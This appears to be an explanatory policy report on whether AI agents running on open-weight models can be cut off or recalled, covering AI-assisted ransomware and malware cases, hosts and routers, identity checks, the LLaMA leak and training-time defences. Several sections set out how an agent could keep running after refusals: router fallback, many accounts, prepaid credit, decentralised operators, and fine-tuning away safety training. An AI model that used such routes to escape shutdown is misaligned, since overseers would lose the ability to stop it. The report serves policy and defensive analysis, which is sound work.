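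Researchers at New York University had made PromptLock. They told CyberScoop that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing, and that ESET had found it there without knowing where it came from. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype, which could search a system, write attack code and compose a ransom note suited to the victim without human involvement. ESET added a correction on 3 September but still calls PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware.

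The case is therefore not evidence that criminals use local models, but it shows that the technique works with modest equipment. Md Raz, the lead author, said the team had used open-source software, rented hardware and "a couple of GPUs". At 4 bits, the weights of gpt-oss-20b take up only about 10 gigabytes. The model does not have to run on the victim's computer, because the program can send its requests to an Ollama server elsewhere.

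PROMPTFLUX, the malware that Google disabled during testing, depended on a key that Google could revoke. OpenAI had no equivalent power over PromptLock, even though it had trained the model PromptLock used. Whoever ran the Ollama server could still have switched it off, and defenders could have blocked the connection to it.

PromptLock was also much simpler than a persistent agent. It had one job with a clear end, so it did not need to keep a record of earlier work, run on a schedule or pay for a server every month.

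## Can the companies that serve open-weight models cut an agent off?

A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can refuse to serve an agent, much as the developer of a closed model can ban an account. But many companies serve the same weights, so the agent's owner can often get the same model from a competitor. A refusal stops the agent only if the other companies refuse it too, or if nobody is available to switch it to one of them.

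### Who sells access to open models

Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out. The sellers include specialist inference hosts such as Together AI, Fireworks and DeepInfra, and large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Competition pushes prices toward the cost of computing, which probably leaves a small host with little money for investigators like those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

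Some hosts let customers choose how much control they have. Together AI offers per-request inference, dedicated hardware for a customer's own model, and GPU clusters. A customer who rents a whole cluster can install their own runtime, in which case Together AI mainly supplies the machines.

OpenRouter, the best-known model router, gives access to more than 400 models through a single API and reported handling 25 trillion tokens a week in May 2026 (Chowdhry, 2026, *OpenRouter*). An OpenClaw agent whose heartbeats use 240,000 tokens a day would account for about one 15-millionth of that traffic. OpenRouter's staff probably wouldn't notice it unless software flagged it or someone complained.

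### The path of one request

Suppose the email agent described earlier uses an open model through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter chooses DeepInfra as the host.

1. The harness sends OpenRouter its API key, the name of the model and the text, including the customer's email.
2. OpenRouter checks the key and the account's remaining credit. It also screens the text for child sexual abuse material.
3. OpenRouter forwards the text to DeepInfra, which holds it in memory while the model runs.
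4. DeepInfra returns the output, and OpenRouter passes it back to the harness.

| Company | Can it read the text? | Does it know the agent's owner? | What can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Yes, as the text passes through | It has the owner's contact and payment details | One request, one model or the whole account |
| Host | Yes, while the model runs | Often not, because its customer is the router | Any request sent to its machines |
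| Payment company | No | Yes, or it knows a cryptocurrency wallet | New purchases of credit |
| Developer of the model | No, unless it is also the host | No | Nothing |

The host therefore has the text but may not know whose agent sent it, while the router has the account details. They can act together. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) lets OpenRouter suspend a customer's access to a model if the company that provides the model asks.

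A router can also make one host's refusal less effective. OpenRouter lets customers fall back automatically to an alternative when cost, performance or uptime suffers (Marks, 2026). If the router treated a host's refusal as an ordinary failure, it could send the same request to the next host, and the agent would keep running.

### What the terms allow

OpenRouter and DeepInfra both reserve broad powers over their customers. The table compares the two companies' privacy pages and their terms, using OpenRouter's terms of 31 August 2026 and DeepInfra's *Terms of Service* of 15 October 2026.

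| | OpenRouter | DeepInfra |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Illegal activity, malware, reselling access, breaking a model's own terms, and unapproved attempts to defeat its safeguards | Illegal, fraudulent or deceptive activity, malware, weapons systems, and reselling access without permission |
| Identity | An email address or other contact details; no false identities or multiple accounts | A service order that both sides sign; no impersonation |
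| Storage of text | None by default, with exceptions for suspected child abuse material and some hosts' abuse checks | None by default, with exceptions for fraud, security incidents and abuse |
| Payment | Credit bought in advance, in dollars through Stripe or in cryptocurrency through Coinbase | Monthly invoices in dollars, by wire transfer or another agreed method |
| Grounds for cutting off a customer | Any reason or none, with or without notice | Include breaking the rules on use and leaving an invoice unpaid |

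According to ConductAtlas, a website that monitors terms of service, Together AI's terms similarly bar customers from developing weapons or malware, and they let the company end a customer's access at any time without giving notice or a reason.

Amazon checks for abuse on Bedrock, its service for hosted models. For some of these models, it keeps inputs and outputs for up to 30 days so that software can check them for abuse later, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon does not share this text with the models' developers.

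OpenRouter's terms require customers to be at least 18 and not to have been banned before. An agent that signed up by itself would break these terms, as would an owner who returned after a ban. OpenRouter would struggle to detect either from an email address, but it may ask for more information later and restrict a customer who does not provide it.

Paying in cryptocurrency does not necessarily protect an agent from being cut off. In the paper on self-funding agents discussed earlier, Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API as services where an agent could pay for inference this way. But the agent still needs an account to spend its OpenRouter credit, and OpenRouter can close that account. If it does so for a breach of the terms, it keeps the unused credit, so the agent loses money as well as access to the model.

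Paying in advance could matter more for an agent without an owner. OpenRouter accepts up to $25,000 in one purchase and may cancel unused credit after 365 days. An agent that used $1 of inference an hour would use $8,760 in a year, so its owner could buy a year of inference at once and then abandon the agent. The agent would not need to earn money to pay for its model that year. OpenRouter could still cut it off, but no unpaid bill would draw attention to it.

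### What a host can notice

Hosts often promise not to store customers' text, which protects privacy but makes some abuse harder to detect. DeepInfra's *Data privacy* says the company keeps requests in memory only while processing them. The company normally logs details such as the cost and an identification number, but it may record a small portion of requests for debugging or security.

A company that keeps no text can still check each request as it arrives. But some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges.

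Developers of closed models have tried different solutions. Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data storage to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI is testing a system that looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. An inference host could copy either approach but might lose customers who chose it because it stores nothing.

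Some hosts on OpenRouter, in a tier called Safety Retention, may keep text from any request to prevent abuse. Customers can exclude these hosts with a privacy setting. A clinic might use this setting to protect patients' data, but it could also help a fraudster avoid scrutiny.

The records that remain could still help an investigator. OpenRouter, for example, stores the number of tokens in each request and does not delete activity logs when users ask it to. A request every thirty minutes, day and night, would suggest an agent on a timer, but would not show whether the agent was answering customers or defrauding them.

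### LameHug

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, identified a campaign that used PROMPTSTEAL, the malware mentioned earlier, which depends on a hosted open-weight model, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. The attackers had used a compromised email account to send Ukrainian officials the malware in an attachment that appeared to come from a ministry. CERT-UA named the malware LameHug. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the agency that oversees CERT-UA, links the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence.

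LameHug contained fixed descriptions of the attackers' tasks, which it sent through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight programming model (The Hacker News, 2025). The model returned one-line Windows commands, and LameHug ran them on the victim's computer. LameHug collected system details, searched the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders for office files, and sent copies to the attackers.

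Alibaba trained the model that LameHug used, but could not cut off the malware's access to it because the requests went to Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have done so by revoking the malware's keys. SSSCIP does not report that anyone did this, so the case does not show how quickly hosts act.

Hugging Face might have struggled to recognise the abuse from the text alone, since system administrators also ask for Windows commands that list files. The victims' network staff may have had a better chance of noticing it. Calls to Hugging Face's API are unusual in most company networks, according to Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a guide to detecting the malware.

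The attackers could have recovered by sending out a new version that used another host or had the commands already written into the program. They could also have run the model themselves, since a 4-bit version fits on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. But copies of LameHug already on victims' computers would have kept calling Hugging Face unless the attackers had a way to update them.

### The chance that one host says yes

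Suppose that 20 hosts serve the model an agent needs, and that each refuses the agent with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one serves it is

$$P = 1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The agent needs only one host, so it has about an 88 percent chance of finding one even though each host is very likely to refuse it. To lower this chance to 10 percent, each host would have to be about 99.5 percent likely to refuse.

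Hosts could do much better by sharing a blocklist. The table assumes that a shared list includes the agent with probability 0.9 and that every host using the list follows it. It assumes the same of a router that decides for the hosts behind it.

| Arrangement | Chance that the agent finds a host |
|---|---|
| All 20 hosts decide separately | 88% |
| 15 hosts share a list and 5 decide separately | 47% |
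| All 20 hosts share a list | 10% |
| A router decides for all 20, and the agent has no other way to reach them | 10% |
| A router decides, but the agent can also apply to each host directly | 89% |

The agent's chance of getting through depends on the number of separate decisions, not the number of hosts. When 15 of the 20 hosts share a list, the agent faces six decisions instead of 20, and its chance is $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 0.47. A router has the same effect only if the agent cannot reach hosts without it. An agent with one account at a host and another at a router gets two chances.

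The 0.9 figure is invented and probably far too high for most agents. A host has no reason to refuse an email agent that looks ordinary. If each host refused with probability 0.5, the agent would almost certainly find one that accepted it.

A shared list also spreads mistakes. Suppose each host wrongly refuses 5 percent of honest customers. If the hosts decide separately, almost no honest customer will be refused by 20 of them in a row. If they all use one list with the same error rate, 5 percent of honest customers lose access to every host. Wrongful refusals can hinder legitimate work. According to Manhattan Institute, safeguards on the leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's staff when they asked for help analysing the July break-in, so they used GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

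A blocklist works only if it identifies customers by something they cannot easily replace. An owner can get a new email address or cryptocurrency wallet in minutes. If a host judges each new account independently, opening 20 accounts at one host gives the owner the same 88 percent chance as opening one account at each of 20 hosts.

### Decentralised networks

Decentralised inference networks spread the work of running models among many independent operators, who usually earn cryptocurrency or other tokens for their computing power. An operator who runs a whole model can normally read requests and refuse them, or leave the network, but cannot stop other operators from accepting the same requests. Some designs split a model across several machines, so most operators receive only intermediate numbers and would find it harder to judge what a request is for.

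If each of 100 operators independently had a 99 percent chance of refusing an agent, the agent would still have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that accepted it. But few operators may have enough hardware to run the largest models, such as Kimi K3.

Some services that call themselves decentralised keep central points of control. DistriAI's *Terms of Service* describe a small platform where people contribute computing power through their browsers and earn tokens. But customers sign in through Google or GitHub, and DistriAI can suspend their accounts. Groq, Google and OpenAI run the language models that customers spend tokens to use, so those companies can refuse requests too.

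A network's managers may not know where a request ends up. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, a guide for customers of a gateway that passes requests to independent operators, warns that operators report their own suppliers and that the gateway cannot verify what they report. An operator who claims to run a model at home might be buying the output from a large host. If that host cut off the operator, it could also unknowingly cut off every agent that relied on the operator.

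A network with no gateway and no accounts would be the hardest to control. An agent could pay each operator directly, so nobody could cut it off by closing an account, and a blocklist would work only if the operators chose to use it.

### Should inference customers have to prove who they are?

Identity checks could make refusals last longer. Anthropic and OpenAI already require them from some customers. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the market research company Forrester expects OpenAI's check to keep out malicious developers and tie each developer to a single organisation. At an inference host, a similar check could catch banned customers who return with a new email address and resellers who open accounts in bulk. It would also make it harder for an agent to open an account by itself, and would give investigators the name of a person who might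 be held responsible for the agent.

Didit, which sells identity checks, goes further and argues that controls on weapons development, child abuse material and sanctions evasion do not work without identifying users. That claim is too strong, because OpenRouter can screen text for child abuse material without knowing who sent it. Knowing who a user is matters more for enforcing a ban than for detecting a dangerous request.

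Checks would miss some of the cases that matter most for long-running agents. An owner can pass the check, pay for a year of inference and then abandon the agent. A thief can use the key of a customer who has already passed. Software can also get through some automated checks, as the criminal's bots did in Anthropic's 2026 report.

Identity checks could considerably reduce customers' privacy. Customers send hosts medical notes, legal questions and business plans, and a check would link this material to a passport or driving licence, at least while the host processes it. Companies can limit the harm by contract. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a contract that lets Persona, the company that performs the checks, use the data only for verification and preventing fraud. Didit itself concedes that checks on a few customers could later extend to everyone, and that Anthropic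 has not promised to limit how far its checks extend.

Small hosts would find the checks harder to afford than large ones would. If a check cost $2, it would use up 40 percent of a new customer's first payment of $5, the minimum on OpenRouter. The host would also need staff to handle rejected documents and appeals, and a large company can spread that expense over many more customers.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that people may respond to identity checks by moving to companies that do not require them or by running their own models with software such as Ollama. The risk is greater for open models, since a customer who leaves one host can get the same model from another. If 19 of 20 hosts checked identity, abusive customers could all move to the last one. No host's safeguards would apply to customers who started running the model themselves.

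A narrower rule might apply only to customers who spend above a set amount. At one dollar an hour, a single agent costs about $720 a month and a group of a hundred costs about $72,000. A threshold of $1,000 a month would exempt most small customers and still cover the large group, unless the group's operator divided the agents among many accounts or hosts. It would also miss a single agent that its owner had abandoned.

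## Can released weights be recalled or restricted afterwards?

Nobody can recall weights once strangers have copied them. The developer can make new copies harder to find and can sometimes get a website to delete its copy, but copies on private machines keep working.

### How a published model spreads

Most people download open weights from Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. Alibaba's Qwen family was the most popular, with 942 million downloads by March 2026, up from 325 million in September 2025.

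The number of copies of a model could be much lower or higher than its download count. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches the weights each time it starts adds many downloads. But a company may download a model once and install it on hundreds of its own servers. A developer who wanted to recall a model would need to know who has it, and download counts do not show that.

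People also change the copies. Some upload the same file under another name, some quantise it to fit smaller hardware, and others fine-tune the model, training it further on their own data. They may then publish a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of changes used with the original weights. Lambert and Brand found that 69 percent of new fine-tuned models and adapters in February 2026 were derived from Qwen. They left out quantised copies and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, and they could not count work kept private.

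If Alibaba deleted every official Qwen page, people who had only an adapter would need to find the original weights elsewhere. People who had a complete fine-tuned model could keep using it, and an inference host that had stored the weights on its own servers could keep running them.

### The LLaMA leak

In 2023 Meta tried to contain weights that had spread without its permission. On 24 February it offered LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

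The link used BitTorrent, a system for sharing files without a central server. People who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so it stays available as long as enough of them remain connected. Meta could ask websites to remove the link, but there was no single server to shut down.

Users soon posted copies of the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta started sending takedown requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, shared one and cautioned users against uploading the weights, according to Vice. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the model, and claimed that most copies of the repository were infringing too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, but this did not remove the files that people had already downloaded.

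In a June letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta that LLaMA would always be available to bad actors. So far it has remained available. More than three years after the leak, an unofficial Hugging Face page, *llama-7b*, still offered the 7-billion-parameter model. The uploader asks people to use it only if Meta has granted them access. The page showed 193,615 downloads in a month in early 2025 and 189,033 in a month in June 2026. In early 2025 it also listed 590 adapters, 17 fine-tuned models and three quantised versions. *ABLE* (2026), a paper on mapping language models, lists 4,983 downloads for another re-upload.

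Meta may not have tried very hard to remove these later copies. In July 2023 it released a better model, Llama 2, for general download, so it had less reason to protect the old one. The BitTorrent copies are stronger evidence of the limits of recall, because Meta could not have removed them even if it had kept trying.

### How far each remedy reaches

*Deleting the original page* ends downloads from that page. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* concludes that nobody can roll back an open release, but that stopping downloads can still slow its spread. Acting quickly matters most for small models, because they download faster. At one gigabit per second, LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes to download at 16 bits, while a 4-bit version of Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, takes about three hours. Few people have room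 for a file that large, so a developer who deleted the page within a day might prevent more copies of Kimi K3 than of a small model.

Developers can use copyright notices to get copies removed from websites that comply. But it is unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a training program rather than a person sets the numbers. In response to a notice from Meta, someone posted a text on GitHub asking for a draft counterclaim on the grounds that nobody can copyright a neural network trained on public data. The developer may also have given up the right to object. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone irrevocable permission to copy and share the model.

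*Ending a user's licence* is possible under stricter terms. Meta's Llama 2 licence covers the trained weights as well as the code. According to the licence text on Hugging Face, Meta can end the agreement with a user who breaks it, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. But Meta would first have to discover the breach and identify the user. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licences prohibited this.

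*Pressure on repositories and publishers* can remove modified versions too. In 2026 a project called Heretic deleted all its Llama derivatives after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. Techyon's account summarizes a Reddit post, so the details are uncertain. Modified versions are hard to find because repositories hold so many, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Some researchers have developed software that works out a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help a repository find copies under other names, though it could not search private computers.

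Releasing a safer successor may lead people to abandon the old model. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its hosted GPT-4o model too flattering, it switched users back to the previous version. Users of open weights have to switch models themselves, and many may not bother. *ABLE* lists 6.4 million downloads for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and only 4.4 million for Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size. Someone who prefers an old model because it refuses less has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

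Withdrawing a released model works best on the people who pose the least danger, because it relies on users to delete their copies. If Meta withdrew the model behind the email agent described earlier and asked users to delete it, an honest firm might comply to avoid legal trouble, but a fraudster running the same agent could ignore the request.

### OpenAI's warning about gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could train the released models to bypass refusals or cause harm "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

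Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. Its safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level of risk. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial training tests before release. But the test covered only the methods that OpenAI had in 2025. If someone invents a better method later, OpenAI can repeat the test but can't withdraw the model.

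Safety training is especially easy to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open models, five of which had extra defences. For each model, at least one modification made it comply with harmful requests while lowering its score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Refusals trained into open weights may therefore stop a casual user, but probably not an owner determined to remove them.

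### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

Some researchers try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. They designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which make up more than 90 percent of the total.
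2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that it judges dangerous.

For most of the training, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. In one test of the removed knowledge, they did no better than chance.

The team then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost about $100 at the rental price assumed earlier of $3 an hour per processor. An attacker with a larger budget could train the models for much longer.

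Filtering also fails when the model can look things up. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, and an agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text, reduced this problem. No combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passages.

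Casper and colleagues consider the method promising for whole fields of science but are unsure whether it can separate skills as closely connected as attacking and defending computers. They also cite a study in which a filter applied to gpt-oss had no useful effect.

### Newer defences

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the model's error $L$ in predicting text. After every 50 of these steps, they took one step that increased its error on some of the removed medical documents. In simplified form, the two steps are

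$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{kept}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta \nabla L_{\text{medical}}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of an ordinary step and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took. It includes a finer filter, described in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), that removes individual words.

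| Defence | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering individual words | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering did, with little damage to its general ability. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger. But retraining still took only 2.09 million tokens, which is roughly the length of 20 novels and about 0.01 percent of the text the model originally learned from.

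Document filtering lasted for only 100,000 tokens of further training in Glarou and Jaggi's study, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million. The difference probably comes mostly from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can get better at that by picking up the style and vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models with factual questions.

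Modular training would let a developer leave out part of a model at release. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to an ordinary model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared core learns from them only part of the time. Deleting the module then removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. They tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

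A developer could publish the core model and offer the virology module only to approved scientists through a hosted service. If it published every module, users could switch on whichever they liked. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked nearly as well as training on filtered text. However, Roland and colleagues let their attacker train the model on only about half a million tokens, and they expect more training to restore some of the knowledge.

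Both filtering and modular training depend on someone labelling the dangerous documents correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses a similar way of confining knowledge to removable weights, which can still work when some dangerous documents are mislabelled.

Defences added after ordinary training remain weaker. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of these defences often report that they survive thousands of steps of training meant to break them, but independent testers usually break them within several hundred.

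### Why none of this is an off switch

Filtering, suppression and modular training limit the knowledge a model contains at release, but they give the developer no way to stop a copy later. If someone discovers a new danger after release, the developer can leave the relevant knowledge out of its next model but cannot remove it from existing copies. A developer also could not remove the abilities that a fraudulent email agent needs, such as writing polite messages and using a payment tool, without making the model useless to honest businesses.

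A developer that wanted an off switch would have to keep control of something users need to run the model. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The developer could lock the model to particular secure hardware, or publish encrypted weights and keep control of the step that encodes each user's input. They consider neither a true open-weight release, because users could not run the full model independently. The encryption method currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than current open models have.

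### What fades with age

Weights become less useful with age, even though the file does not change. The gpt-oss models have no information from after June 2024 unless someone retrains them or supplies it. Most companies may have fixed the flaws that an old hacking model can exploit, but the model would still be dangerous to those that have not, such as owners of Ollama servers who missed the security update described earlier.

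An old model may also be too limited for new software. The original LLaMA could process about 2,000 tokens at once, while an OpenClaw heartbeat uses 2,000 to 5,000 even without the conversation history. LLaMA would therefore make a poor persistent agent, although it can still write spam. Current open models can use tools and process long histories, so they may stay useful for running agents for longer.

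Most users eventually move to better models. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later, though their figures cover only the ten most-used models each month. Inference hosts have little reason to keep serving a model that few people want. In early 2025 none of the hosts that work with Hugging Face offered the leaked LLaMA model.

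People can still run the leaked model themselves. In June 2026 its Hugging Face page included instructions for running it with software much newer than the model. An owner who wants to keep an agent on an old model may eventually have to self-host the model.

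## How much should irreversibility count in decisions to release weights?

Irreversibility is a reason for caution, but whether a developer should release a model's weights also depends on how likely the model is to prove harmful, how much worse the harm would be than if the model were hosted, and what people would lose if the weights stayed private.

The usual argument for caution has three premises:

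1. *Nobody can undo a release.* The developer can slow new downloads but cannot recall the copies that people already have.
2. *Harms may appear late.* People keep finding new ways to use and retrain old weights.
3. *Waiting keeps the choice open.* A developer that hosts a model this year can publish it next year, but one that publishes this year cannot go back to hosting alone.

Llama 3.1 405B illustrates the second premise. Meta released its weights in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers showed that an existing open model could learn to reason at length before answering by training on about 1,000 worked examples. Anyone with a copy of Llama could then try the same training, which Meta could not have tested before the release.

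Seger and colleagues (2023) made one of the best-known versions of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They concluded that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first, but expected that some of these might become safe to publish once defences improved. Developers could get some of the benefits of publishing in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers controlled access.

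The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was less worried. Its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later, and advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act. NTIA's aim of keeping the government's options open can conflict with Seger and colleagues' aim of keeping the developer's open, because a government that restricts releases later can do nothing about models published in the meantime.

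NTIA's approach works better if dangerous capabilities become apparent in closed models well before open models have them. Withers's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag between closed and open models. By early 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at only about four months.

### A two-period model

The three premises favour waiting only if the harm that waiting prevents outweighs the benefits it delays. A simple model makes this comparison explicit.

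Suppose a developer has to decide what to do with a new model over two periods. If the model is harmless, society gains $b$ per period from public weights or $h$ from hosted access. Public weights are worth more, because people can adapt the model and run it privately. With probability $q$, the model proves harmful and causes a net loss of $L$ in each period that it is available. Everyone learns whether it is harmful at the end of the first period. A developer that hosts the model can then withdraw it, but one that published the weights cannot. The expected values are

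$$V_{\text{release}} = 2(1-q)b - 2qL$$

$$V_{\text{host}} = 2(1-q)h - qL$$

Release is therefore better when

$$2(1-q)(b-h) > qL$$

The left side is the extra benefit of public weights, and the right side is the expected loss in the second period, which only hosting can prevent.

Suppose $b = 10$, $h = 6$ and $q = 0.05$. The left side is 7.6. If $L = 100$, the right side is 5 and the developer should publish. If $L = 200$, the right side is 10 and the developer should host. The two choices are equally good when $L = 152$.

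The developer also has a third choice, which is to host the model for one period and publish it if it proves harmless. Its expected value is

$$V_{\text{wait}} = (1-q)(h+b) - qL$$

| Loss per period if harmful | Release now | Host for both periods | Host, then release if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **14.0** | 8.9 | 12.7 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 6.4 | **10.2** |
| 200 | −1.0 | 1.4 | **5.2** |

Waiting is the best choice even when $L = 100$, where immediate release is better than permanent hosting. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger argument for delaying a release than for never releasing the weights.

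The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. With $L = 200$, permanent hosting beats immediate release if the model has a 5 percent chance of proving harmful but not if it has a 3 percent chance, and two careful experts could easily disagree by that much.

Waiting also helps only if the developer learns something from it. Suppose one period of hosting exposes the harm in a harmful model only half the time. With $L = 100$, the value of waiting falls from 10.2 to 7.7, and immediate release is better again. Hosting could miss the harm if it appears only after someone retrains the weights, which users of a hosted model usually cannot do freely. A developer can partly make up for this by trying such retraining itself before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

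### What if a similar model is already public?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) accepts that developers of open models cannot withdraw access. But it argues that only the marginal risk, the harm that the release itself adds, should count.

Kapoor and colleagues propose that researchers estimate a new open model's marginal risk by first identifying a specific threat, then asking how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. Researchers can judge what the model adds and how easily defenders could respond only after those steps. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the misuse studies they examined had not done enough of this to establish a marginal risk.

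In the two-period model, $L$ should therefore include only added losses. Suppose a harmful model would cause losses of 200 per period, but an equally capable model is already public and would let people do 90 percent of that damage. The added loss is 20, so the right side of the inequality falls from 10 to 1. The left side is still 7.6, so the developer should publish.

A similar model that is already public also reduces the benefit of a new release, because most people who want private, adaptable weights can use the existing one. Suppose the new release adds only a tenth of the original benefit, so that $b - h$ falls from 4 to 0.4. The left side is then 0.76, which is less than 1, so hosting is better again. A developer that counts only the added harm but counts the full benefit will publish too readily.

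How much a new open model adds also depends on which existing technology it is compared with. It may add little compared with the best closed models, which people can already use, but the providers of those models can refuse dangerous requests and ban users. In the AISI and CAISI hacking tests, Kimi K3 got less far than the strongest closed US models but much further than GLM-5.2, an earlier open model. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more relevant for an attacker whom closed providers would ban.

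Critics of the marginal-risk argument answer that it can justify every release in a sequence. This can happen in two ways:

- *Each developer counts on the others.* Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each expects the other to publish. Each can claim that its own release adds almost nothing. If both publish, the public bears the whole loss, although neither developer counted it.
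- *Each step is too small to measure.* Suppose ten successive models each add 20 to the possible loss, but tests can detect only differences above 30. Every model then looks no worse than the one before it, but the tenth adds 200 to the loss that was possible before the first.

The marginal-risk argument does not have to fail in this way. If developers accurately measured the risk each model added and compared it only with models already public, the added risks would sum to the total. In practice, a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on a particular date, might be safer.

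### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, listed possibilities including trade restrictions on Moonshot, sanctions, and an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to oppose a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). He shared Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported that 235 companies had signed it by early August, and the total later passed 270, according to Microsoft. The signatories include OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, OpenClaw, Ollama and Together AI. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software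 for open models, so they would gain from more releases.

The signatories accept the first premise of the argument for caution, that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models. They also say open weights increase competition and give customers more control. In terms of the two-period model, they are claiming that $b - h$ is large and that open release may even reduce $L$.

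They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This conflicts with the second premise, because a model's weights may be on thousands of machines by the time someone demonstrates that it is harmful. The finding could then only affect later releases.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later. He said the company had never called for a ban on open weights. He also said that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because the users he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But he considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones, partly because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

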